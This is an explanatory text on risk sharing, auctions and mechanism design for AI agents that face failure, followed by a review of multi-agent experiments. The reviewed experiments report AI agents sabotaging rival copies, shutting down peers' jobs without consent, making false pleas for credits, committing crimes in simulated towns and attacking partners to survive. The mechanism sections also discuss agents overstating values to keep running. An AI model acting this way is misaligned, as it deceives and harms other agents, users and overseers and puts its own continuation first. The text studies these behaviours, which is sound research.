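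A scheduler that controls every agent's compute can enforce a sharing rule. Agents that control their own budgets, or work for different principals, will keep to the rule only if they gain by it. Economists call the second case risk sharing with limited commitment.

Suppose an agent and its partner each produce 1 unit in every round they survive. In each round, the agent runs short with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, independently. An agent that runs short fails unless its partner has enough and gives up *g* units to save it. The job continues after each round with probability *w*.

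Let *L* be what the agent expects to earn in later rounds if it is alone, and *V* what it expects if it still has a partner and both keep to the agreement. Then

*L* = *w*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*)

*V* = *w*[(1 − *pq*)(1 + *V*) − (1 − *p*)*qg*].

Here *pq* is the chance that both run short at once, so that neither can help, and (1 − *p*)*q* is the chance that the agent has to help. If the agent refuses, its partner fails and the agent expects *L*. If it helps, it gives up *g* now and expects *V*. It will therefore keep to the agreement if

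*g* ≤ *V* − *L*.

This is the participation condition. Since *V* itself depends on *g*, the agent has to allow for the cost of helping again later. For *w* = 0.95, these are the most units an agent will give up:

| Agent's own risk per round | Partner's risk 10% | Partner's risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The agent best able to help has the least reason to do so, because the job will probably end before it needs help itself. If a rescue takes 2 units from the rescuer, an agent with a 1% risk won't save a partner with a 10% risk. But the partner can make the safer agent willing by giving it 0.16 units for each round they both survive. The partner still expects about 15 units from later rounds, compared with 6 if it were alone.

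If both agents know when the job will end, the agreement collapses by backward induction, because neither has a reason to help in the last round. In the survival game, this collapse could be stopped, because having a partner made each round safer even if that partner defected. The agreement is also harder to sustain if the principal will restore a failed partner anyway.

The simulations provide little evidence about what a single agent gains by refusing to help while the others still do. In Lightner, Pisor and Hagen's *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (2023), refusals always lowered survival after 50 years, and lowered it more in larger groups. But all members of a group refused equally often, so the result measures only the group's loss.

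### How pooling goes wrong

A guaranteed reserve can make agents careless, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example of an agent that chooses between careful and fast work, careful work was better only if the later rounds were worth more than 9 units. If a shared reserve rescues the agent nine times out of ten, the later rounds have to be worth more than 109 units. The fast worker also needs rescuing ten times as often, and its colleagues bear most of the loss. Aktipis and colleagues note that Maasai partners expect each other to manage their herds responsibly, which may limit such carelessness.

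The likely sign in an AI system's logs is that, once an agent has access to the pool, it retries more, makes larger calls or takes riskier steps on tasks of the same difficulty, and then requests help more often. Harder tasks would also increase requests, so a principal should assign similar tasks at random to agents with and without access.

Agents can also hide what they have, either to get help or to avoid giving it. This seems rare among herders. A Maasai herder could keep cattle in someone else's herd, but Aktipis and colleagues found that the number of animals in a herder's herd correlated with the number he owned at 0.98 among the Mukogodo Maasai and 0.97 among the Karimojong of Uganda. An AI agent may find it easier to exaggerate how much its task still needs than to hide a balance that the platform measures. The logs would show agents that ask for help and then finish with units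 left over, refuse requests they could have met, or move budget to a sub-agent just before reporting a shortage.

Unneeded requests may do less harm than refusals. In Lightner and colleagues' simulations, unneeded requests barely affected survival as long as agents in real need still asked and received help. The researchers also asked 218 Maasai how many of 20 cows they would give a partner. The average was 2.8 after a drought and 2.4 for a second wife's bridewealth, and only one person refused to give any. A principal that can't check every claim might therefore do better to grant doubtful requests, at least while the pool is well stocked. Payments can encourage truthful reports, as the next section explains.

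Pooling is least useful when a shock hits everyone at once. If one draw gives both agents in the first example either 0 or 2 units each, an average of one survives whether or not they share. In Campennì and colleagues' simulations, gifts lost their advantage over loans once more than about 70% of shocks affected the whole network, and few herders survived under either rule. The Maasai use the name *Emutai*, "the wiping out", for such a period of drought and epidemics in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

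A shared shock and a drained pool can both make many agents fail together, but they should produce different patterns. After a shared shock, such as a server fault or a sudden price rise, agents outside the pool fail at the same time as those inside, and requests for help arrive all at once. If the pool spreads the failure, agents outside it keep running, and agents that recently gave help fail soon after those they helped.

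The number of survivors alone can be misleading, too. Hao and colleagues found that support networks raised survival by more than half, but also that survival was higher when disasters kept striking the same places. Those disasters eliminated a few agents early and later struck places where nobody was left. In such a system, logged failures would decline even though the system had become no safer, so a principal should also record which agents each shock hit and whether they were still running.

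## Deciding which agent takes a risk for the others

Agents can split a reserve, but sometimes one agent has to take the whole risk. Suppose three instances, agents 1, 2 and 3, have different principals and share a failing server. One of them must repair it from inside, which ends that agent's run with probability 0.5. Their remaining runs are worth 10, 4 and 7 units to them, so by doing the repair they would lose an average of 5, 2 and 3.5 units, respectively. The repair is a self-risking act, in which an agent lowers its own chance of survival or success to help others.

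Agent 2 should do the repair because it has the least to lose. But only the agent itself knows what its run is worth, so any agent could try to avoid the job by exaggerating that value. If they all wait for a volunteer, as in the volunteer's dilemma, perhaps nobody will act.

A mechanism is a set of rules, chosen for the behaviour they induce, that turns what agents report or do into decisions and payments. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is each agent's best strategy whatever the others report. It satisfies participation if an honest agent never expects to lose by joining. It has a balanced budget if the payments agents make cover the payments they receive.

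### A second-price auction for a risky job

In a second-price procurement auction, each agent reports its cost. The agent with the lowest report does the job and receives the second-lowest report as payment. Here agent 2 does the repair and receives 3.5 units, for an expected gain of 1.5. If its run ends, it is half a unit worse off than if it had stayed out.

Honesty is the best strategy because an agent's report affects whether it gets the job but not how much it is paid for it. Agent 2 receives 3.5 units if it reports anything below 3.5, and it loses a profitable job if it reports anything above 3.5. Agent 3 could win by reporting less than 2, but it would then receive 2 units for a job that costs it 3.5. In general, an agent gains from the job only if the lowest rival report is above its own cost, and an honest report wins in exactly those cases.

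If the winner received the amount it reported instead, agent 2 would do better to ask for more than 2, and would have to guess how much more. If it asked for 4 and agent 3 asked for 3.6, the job would go to the wrong agent.

AI agents don't always find the best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested them in auctions where the highest bidder buys an item at the second-highest bid. Four older models bid an average of $0.50 to $5.30 below their true values, which ranged from $0 to $49. They often did so to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. In procurement, the equivalent mistake would be to overstate costs.

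Raising the price gradually and letting bidders drop out at any time cut the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. For the repair, the price falls instead. Agent 1 drops out at 5 and agent 3 at 3.5, so agent 2 gets the job at 3.5. Each agent only has to check whether the current price still covers its cost.

Newer models were off by an average of 3 cents in the sealed auction, but wording could still mislead them. When the rules described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70, because it often used the formula for a different auction. The change in wording didn't affect GPT-5. Designers should therefore test the exact wording of the instructions as well as the rules.

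### When the agents have to pay for the job themselves

If no outsider pays the 3.5 units, the money has to come from the agents. They could split agent 2's cost equally, so that each loses 0.67, but agent 2 could then profit by reporting a cost just under 3.5.

In *Fair imposition*, Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2004) study a centre that can force agents to do a job and to make payments. Each agent reports its cost of doing the job. With three agents, their first rule pays the agent that does the job the second-lowest reported cost, and charges every agent a third of the second-lowest cost reported by the other agents. Their second rule instead charges every agent a third of the lowest cost reported by the others. Under both rules, agents do best by reporting truthfully, because no agent's report affects its own charge.

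| Expected gain or loss | Equal split, if all were honest | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (cost 5) | −0.67 | −1.17 | −0.67 |
| Agent 2 (cost 2, does the job) | −0.67 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Agent 3 (cost 3.5) | −0.67 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Centre | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The first rule leaves the centre with a surplus, which it can't simply return to the agents without giving them a new reason to lie. The second rule needs a subsidy of at most the difference between the two lowest costs.

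Porter and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can always keep every agent's loss within an equal share of the second-lowest cost, which is 1.17 here, without a subsidy. The first rule keeps each loss within an equal share of the third-lowest cost. It also charges agent 3 more than agent 1, although agent 3 could do the job at a lower cost. They call this a competence penalty and show that every truthful mechanism has one if it needs no subsidy and limits each agent's loss to an equal share of the highest cost.

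Agents 1 and 3 lose under both rules, so neither rule satisfies participation. The rules are therefore suitable where a platform controls every agent's budget, but not where agents can leave.

### What survival stakes break

In the auction, a payment of 3.5 units is worth the same to agent 2 whether or not its run ends. If agent 2 receives the payment after the job and can use it only while running, the payment is worth 1.75 on average, which is less than the agent's cost of 2. To cover its expected loss, an agent that fails with probability *q* must receive *q*/(1 − *q*) times the value of its remaining run if it survives. This multiple is 1 at *q* = 0.5 and 9 at *q* = 0.9, and no such payment is enough if failure is certain.

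Paying the agent in advance helps if it can spend the money before the job, for example on finishing part of its own task. But an agent that has already been paid may skip the job. It is safer for a third party to hold the payment and release it to the agent's principal, who can still use it if the agent fails.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) largely equates an agent with its provider, so the agent's payoff is what users pay minus the cost of the work. Each agent's bid should then reflect what its principal would lose if the run ended. An agent that wants to continue for its own sake might still overstate that loss, while one that others could talk into ending its run might report almost none.

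*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a model may have no single true value to report, because it can rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. It proves that for any payment rule in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) family, which includes the second-price auction, some assignment of prompts makes honesty a losing strategy. This is a good reason for the principal to set the value before the auction, for instance from the unfinished work in the agent's log, instead of asking the agent.

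Agents that are easy to copy create another problem. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies bidders that submit several bids under different names. When only one repair is needed, extra bids don't help agent 2, since they can only lower the price it receives. But suppose the server needs two repairs, and neither is useful without the other. One agent could do both for 2 units each, and its only rival would do both for a total of 7. Under the VCG rule, the agent receives 7 if it bids under one name. If it poses as two agents that can each do one repair, each name receives 5 (the rival's 7 minus the other name's 2), for a total of 10.

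*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes another auction protocol, in which bidders do best by bidding their true values even when they can use false names, but the result isn't always efficient. A platform that can check which instances belong to the same principal can avoid this loss of efficiency.

Agents can also collude. If agent 3 reports 5 instead of 3.5, agent 2 receives 1.5 units more, and the two can share the gain. If all three collude, only a maximum price set in advance limits what they receive.

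The closest evidence comes from AI agents that set prices in simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36%, while four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. Pairing the language models with agents that used a different learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion. Having more bidders, and bidders of different kinds, might therefore help prevent collusion over risky jobs, although these experiments did not test bidding for such jobs.

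### When agents differ in their chance of success

So far, any agent could do the repair, and the agents differed only in what they would lose. Now suppose a successful repair is worth 20 units to the principal, and each agent has its own chance of success, which only that agent knows. Success is separate from survival, since an agent may complete the repair and still lose its run.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected net value of assigning the job |
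|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 × 0.9 − 5 = 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 × 0.5 − 2 = 8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 20 × 0.8 − 3.5 = 12.5 |

Agent 1 should now do the job, although it has the most to lose. But if agents are asked for their chance of success and paid a fixed amount per success, they all have an incentive to exaggerate that chance. The standard VCG payment doesn't remove this incentive, because it depends on the winner's own reported reliability.

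Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, solve this by making the payment depend on what happens. The job goes to the agent with the highest reported net value. That agent receives the full value of the job if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases pays the highest net value that any other agent reported. Agent 1 therefore gains 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 units if it succeeds and pays 12.5 if it fails. After its cost of 5, its expected gain is

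0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 12.5 − 5 = 0.5,

which is exactly how much more net value it provides than agent 3. If agent 2 claimed to be certain of success, it would win the job, but it would receive only 7 units for a success and pay 13 for a failure. With its real chance of 0.5, it would lose 5 units on average. An agent that accepts the job and then makes no effort has to pay the fine too.

The principal also has an expected gain of 12.5 after payments. For a single job or several independent ones, the mechanism is truthful and efficient, satisfies the participation constraint, and never leaves the principal with an expected loss.

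### Fines that a failed agent can't pay

The fine is the weak point because an agent can't lose more than it has left, a limit economists call limited liability. An agent whose run ended during the job may have nothing left. If nobody can collect fines, agent 2 gains an average of 0.5 × 7 − 2 = 1.5 units by claiming to be certain of success. A fine of 3 would deter it, but stopping agent 3 from overstating its chance would take a fine of at least 10.5, which is more than agent 3's entire remaining run is worth. A bidder could also send a new copy with an empty reserve, which would have little to lose by failing.

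Some models exclude fines. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), payments to the agent can't be negative, so a principal can discourage poor work only by withholding rewards. In models that allow fines, the hiring principal can collect a deposit before the job or fine the agent's own principal.

Porter and colleagues offer a different solution for cases where the centre can verify costs afterwards. The centre reimburses the agent's cost and adds a small share of the net gain, or deducts the same share of a net loss. If the share is a tenth and agent 1's verified cost is 5, agent 1 receives 6.5 units after a success and 4.5 after a failure, so it never pays a fine. This works for visible costs, such as compute used or unsaved work, but the centre can't verify a private wish to keep running. An agent also loses very little by lying if the share is very small.

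### Impossibility results

Stronger limits apply when jobs are linked. Suppose two agents must each do one repair, and the pair of repairs is worth 3 units only if both succeed. The whole 3 units would be lost without either agent's repair. If both are sure to succeed at no cost, the mechanism therefore pays each agent 3, and the principal loses 3 because it pays 6 for repairs worth 3.

Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always be truthful, be efficient, make agents willing to participate and protect the principal from an expected loss when there are at least two agents and two jobs and the value of one job depends on the others. A mechanism can meet the first three requirements if it doesn't have to protect the principal.

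The same four goals also conflict if one job can start only after another succeeds, as when an agent must restore a database before a colleague can use it. If jobs are linked in both ways, even the first three are incompatible. The best remaining option is a mechanism where honesty is an agent's best strategy *if the others are honest too*. Under this mechanism, an agent may have to pay a fine because a colleague failed, even if it never got a chance to do its own job. Porter and colleagues couldn't extend the mechanism to cover deliberate failures, since an agent that fails early avoids the cost of its later jobs.

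### Whether agents know and accept their risks

Paying by results also requires agents to be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains. *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2016) proves that the approach is truthful in general if and only if agents meet this condition. As in gambler's ruin, an agent that cares only about survival is risk-neutral when the odds are even, but otherwise it may refuse a contract with a good average return or accept a bad gamble.

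Finally, an honest report can still be inaccurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to estimate whether agents running on the same model had solved 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% success rate when the actual rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, an agent this overconfident would win jobs it shouldn't take and lose money on them.

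A principal can use past results to correct the average error in an agent's estimates of its chance of success, but this doesn't show which tasks the agent will fail. Before starting work, GPT-5.2 Codex gave a task it would complete a higher estimate than one it would fail only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also finds that models are overconfident but better than chance at telling which tasks they can do.

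Another option is to ask the agents to judge one another's chances of success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) extends fault-tolerant mechanisms to this case. Zhao and colleagues show that when the other agents are honest, honesty remains an agent's best strategy only if the combined estimate changes linearly with each agent's opinion, as a weighted average does.

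### Assigning the risk without payments

Without payments, an agent will submit whichever report gives it the lowest chance of being assigned a dangerous job, no matter how much it would actually lose by doing the job. The incentive to misreport disappears only if an agent's report doesn't affect its own chance of being chosen, so a mechanism without payments can't reliably find the agent with the least to lose.

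| Method | Expected cost of one repair | Who bears the loss | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 2 | mostly whoever pays for the job | costs differ widely and payments work |
| Lottery | 3.5 | the agent drawn | costs are similar |
| Rotation | 3.5 on average | each agent in turn | small risks recur often |
| Rationing rule | depends on the loss to divide | all agents, in shares set by the rule | the loss can be divided |
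| Assignment by a common principal | 2, if it knows the costs | the principal | one principal owns all the agents |

A lottery chooses an agent regardless of how much it would lose, so the loss is 1.5 units higher on average than with the auction. Before the draw, each agent's expected loss is only a third of what it would lose if chosen. Afterwards, agent 1 might face a loss of 5 with no compensation, so someone has to be able to enforce the result. If the draw is among instances, a principal can reduce the chance that one of its own is chosen by registering fewer of them, which is the opposite of bidding under false names.

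Rotation works best for small risks. If a job has a 1% chance of ending an agent's run and comes up 30 times, three agents that take turns each have a 90% chance of surviving their ten jobs, compared with 74% for one agent that does all 30. But when the job has a 50% chance of ending a run, the first agent may be gone before anyone else takes a turn. If the job might not recur, going last is an advantage, so the agents should draw lots for the order.

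Rationing rules come from the bankruptcy problem, in which creditors' claims add up to more than the estate. Suppose the repair is safe but uses 9 of the agents' combined 21 units of reserve, leaving 12 to meet claims of 10, 4 and 7.

| Rule | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Agent 2 gets if it claims 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claims | 5.7 | 2.3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Equal losses | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3.7 |
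| Equal amounts, up to each claim | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Agent 2 gains by exaggerating under the first two rules but not under the third, known as the uniform rule. The economist Hervé Moulin describes this rule as efficient, truthful and fair when each agent has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is from that amount. Agent 1, which has the largest claim, bears most of the loss, giving up 6 of the 9 units. But like equal division of a pool, the rule can end every run. If each agent needs 5 units to survive, none does, while either of the other rules saves agent 1.

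If all three agents work for one principal, that principal bears the loss whichever agent it picks, and payments between the agents don't change the total. It may still have to find out how much it would lose with each agent. *COALESCE* (2025) describes a long-established method, the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager announces a task, agents submit bids and the manager picks one. In *Agora* (2026), the bids depend on each agent's confidence, corrected for past errors, and on its price and speed. These bids leave out the value of the run at risk, so a principal would have to add it when using the method for dangerous jobs.

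A common principal can also reduce the risk before choosing an agent. It could start a new copy for the repair, with no unfinished work to lose, or save each agent's state first. If a restored agent keeps 90% of the value of its run, the three losses fall to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.35. Choosing the agent with the smallest loss instead of drawing lots then saves only 0.15 units on average, and collecting the bids may use up more than that.

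## Testing the models against the behaviour of AI agents

All the predictions so far assume that agents respond to payoffs. Experiments with AI agents can test this assumption, but a result counts for or against a model only if the modeller worked out the model's prediction beforehand.

### What a good test needs

Suppose an AI agent plays 20 rounds of the two-agent survival game with a scripted partner that always cooperates. An agent that cares only about its own survival should cooperate in the first round if the lone survival probability is 0.8, and defect if it is 0.99. An agent that wants as many survivors as possible should cooperate in both versions. The experimenter needs to run both versions because an agent that cooperates at 0.8 could be selfish, team-minded, or in the habit of cooperating.

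An agent paired with a scripted partner has a best reply against which its choices can be judged. When both players are free to choose, a game may have several equilibria, and an agent that departs from one may be following another. Scripted partners can't show what happens when many agents adapt to one another, so testing a whole team also requires groups of agents.

The agent also has to understand what is at stake, so the instructions should state the survival probabilities and whether anyone will restore a failed agent, since reliable restarts change the best choice. Afterwards, the experimenter can ask the agent which move gave the better chance of survival. If an agent answers correctly but doesn't act on the answer, as happened in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, misunderstanding doesn't fully explain its choice.

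Some predictions are hard to test by running the game from the start. At a lone survival probability of 0.8, the agent should defect only in the last six rounds, but in a 50-round game just 7% of cooperating pairs would still be intact by then. Starting new games with six rounds left requires fewer runs.

A test needs many runs. If an agent attacks its partner in five runs out of six, the 95% confidence interval for its true attack rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%. With 83 attacks in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 74% and 90%. The experimenter should also vary the wording of the prompt, including whether it mentions a game or simulation. If a change in wording changes the result, the payoffs alone don't explain the agent's behaviour.

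### Sharing a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where agents for different users share a scarce resource. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a set of jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In one example, four users want 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The shortage puts the users' jobs at risk, but not the agents' own runs.

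The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the exact optimum. This is also the team optimum if the team's goal is to maximise the value of finished work. The baseline is a single agent that serves every user.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

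Many agents did nothing, although selfish agents in such a game should rush to claim tokens before the others do. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, those shares fell to 10% and 25%.

This looks more like the volunteer's dilemma, where each agent is less likely to act in a larger group. The formula for that game, fitted to the teams of four, predicts that 19% of Sonnet 5 agents and 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents will act in teams of sixteen. The prediction is too high for Sonnet 5 but close for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the scenarios also differed between team sizes, and the game's assumptions don't match what these agents faced, because an idle agent was letting down its own user rather than leaving a shared task to others.

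Some agents also shut down or shrank their peers' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. A selfish agent might do this to free tokens for its own user, but a team-minded agent might also do it when the other job is less valuable, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The interference alone therefore doesn't show whether the agents were selfish or team-minded.

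Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, the team with a lead beat the single agent with four or eight users. These results fit the volunteer's dilemma, as did the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' study.

Some failures came from timing rather than incentives. In some scenarios, agents placed a joint order or booking, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order or booking. But that agent had the message in its context, the text it was working from, only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. A modeller who assumed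 that agents know each other's wishes would have mistaken this timing fault for selfishness.

The rush that theory predicts sometimes happens. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This is a tragedy of the commons, because each extra request may help its sender, but together the requests block everyone.

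### Copies that make the same choice

In the budget standoff, two copies with the same instructions needed something that differed between them, such as an instance number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests a larger version of this problem. Nine agents choose between services that can complete eight requests in total. If all nine choose independently with the same probability, even the best probability completes only 7.40 requests on average. (Two services with room for six and two requests would give exactly these figures, with each agent choosing the larger one 74% of the time.)

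The experimenters gave the agents numbers, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each agent. Both conditions used the same numbers and prompts overall, and only the grouping changed. Groups whose agents had different numbers left less capacity unused. In Sol and Gemini, two of the models tested, agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, yet the group results differed markedly, which testing one agent at a time would not have shown.

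The game models predict that shared inputs make it harder for copies to split up, but not that agents will persist with a choice that leaves them worse off. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that AI agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road that had become less crowded, and attributes this to similar models reacting to shared information. Of 240 people, 129 had an average time below 60 minutes, but no agent did. If the emptier road was also faster, the agents' choices weren't a Nash equilibrium, because any single agent could have gained by switching.

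It also shows why a test should report results for each type of participant. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, but when most members were agents, the agents had higher costs than the people.

### Helping at little or no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes almost all conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for pieces, send copies of its own, and submit finished tasks. Sending takes nothing away from the sender, and the instructions tell every agent to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program completes 204 tasks by requesting every piece it needs and sending every piece requested of it.

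If agents care only about their own revenue, they are indifferent between sending and withholding. Full sharing and no sharing are then both equilibria, so the selfish model makes no definite prediction. If agents follow the instructions, there is only one sensible plan, and they should come close to 204. The eight AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, completed between 6% and 79% of that number.

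To find out why, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. The agents mainly had to send what others asked for when requests were automatic, and had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks when sharing was automatic.

| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
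| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but often didn't share. In its private reasoning, it described pieces of information as bargaining chips, although the game had no market. GPT-4.1-mini mostly failed at the work. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Its drop from 50% to 17% may have come partly from the large number of automatic requests rather than from unwillingness to share.

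Yadav and colleagues then paid senders a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent, so even a selfish agent should have sent everything. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. The increase fits the theory, but the remaining gap doesn't, since o3 had completed nearly all the tasks when sharing was automatic.

The theory predicts that when helping uses up a limited reserve, agents with less to spare will help less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied how many turns an agent had to finish its own task while another agent might need a favour. Agents did favours 86% of the time with 15 turns and 43% of the time with 8. With 4 turns they never did favours, but still completed 98% of their own tasks.

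This matches the prediction about reserves, but an instruction to help when possible raised the rate of favours to 87% with the same four turns. So four turns were usually enough for a favour, and the agents had been giving their own task more priority than the budget required. A model fitted only to the runs without that instruction would have overestimated what an agent gives up by helping.

### Incompatible tasks on one system

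Anthropic also gave three copies of a Claude model tasks that couldn't all succeed. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies had four hours. The experimenters ran 120 episodes per model.

Every model tested began sabotaging its rivals. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. A locked-out agent can no longer act on the shared system, so it has failed in the sense used here unless someone restores its access.

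With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed on a way to stop, but agents had often locked out their rivals first. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter, force decided 60–61% of the episodes with these older models.

The game resembles Hawk-Dove with three players. Only one rewrite can win, and continued fighting can leave the program unusable for everyone. In some episodes all but one agent gave up, which matches the pure-strategy equilibria. The theory also predicts collisions between identical copies. However, nobody assigned payoffs to winning, yielding or fighting, so the theory gives no truce rate to compare with the observed 98%.

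The truces also involved moves that the simple game leaves out. Agents explained their instructions to each other, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a performance contest, and the losers accepted the result. A contest can settle who yields, much as a lottery would, but agents can manipulate the choice of contest. One agent working in the language Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

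In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This result fits the standard model, in which mutual defection is an equilibrium. It does not support the idea that copies will cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does, though that reasoning requires agents to know they are copies.

### A simulated world where agents can run out of energy

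*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) places ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. An agent is gone for good if it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it. Agents can transfer credits to each other. They can also steal, punch and burn down buildings, although the rules forbid all three. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models.

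| Town | Agents left after 15 days | Share of actions that were crimes | Confirmed false pleas for credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | from 0.04% (Claude) to 4.2% (Gemini) | 7 |

The comparison between towns gives little support to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which presents the crimes as a response to the struggle for survival. The Gemini town had 683 crimes, according to Fortune (2026), and everyone survived. The GPT-5-mini town had two crimes and lasted seven days, because its agents neglected their own survival. No town had unlimited energy, so the experiment can't show how much crime there would have been if survival had not been at risk.

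The false pleas are more directly relevant to the theory of shared reserves. An agent would tell one colleague after another that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The theory predicts such claims when donors can't check what a recipient has. They were most common in the Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, so counting only forbidden actions would have missed them. Hiding reserves seems rare among Maasai herders, but it happened in four of these five towns. A principal that lets agents request help should therefore show donors the requester's actual balance.

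Models also behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in a town of their own, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. A modeller who measures an agent's strategy in one population therefore can't assume it will be the same in another. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, with different numbers. They used cheaper models to keep costs down, so the results can't be used to rank the companies' best models.

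*Emergence World* has too many possible actions for anyone to compute an equilibrium, so it is more useful for deciding what a model should include, such as false requests and the influence of neighbours, than for testing one.

### Earlier experiments

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of three older simulations that are still common reference points. Its agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, in a stochastic game where the collapse of the stock is an absorbing state. Suppose a lake is full at 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's fishing doubles. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month forever, but if they take 20 each, nothing is left after the first month.

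Agents in GovSim often overused the resource, as the theory predicts for selfish players. They did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. That prompt left the payoffs unchanged, so a model based only on payoffs can't explain the improvement.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. Standing still used one unit per step, so each agent could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other and took its energy. An agent whose only goal is to survive as long as possible should attack immediately.

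GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in half of the trials. The game predicts GPT-4o's behaviour fairly well but doesn't predict Haiku's at all. However, the prompt gave the agents no goal, so Haiku may have been playing well for a different payoff from the one the game assumes.

The sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks without the sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was sensitive to the kind of story it seemed to be in. The percentages and averages are consistent with six trials per condition. With so few trials, even a change from five attacks to one would not be statistically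 significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08).

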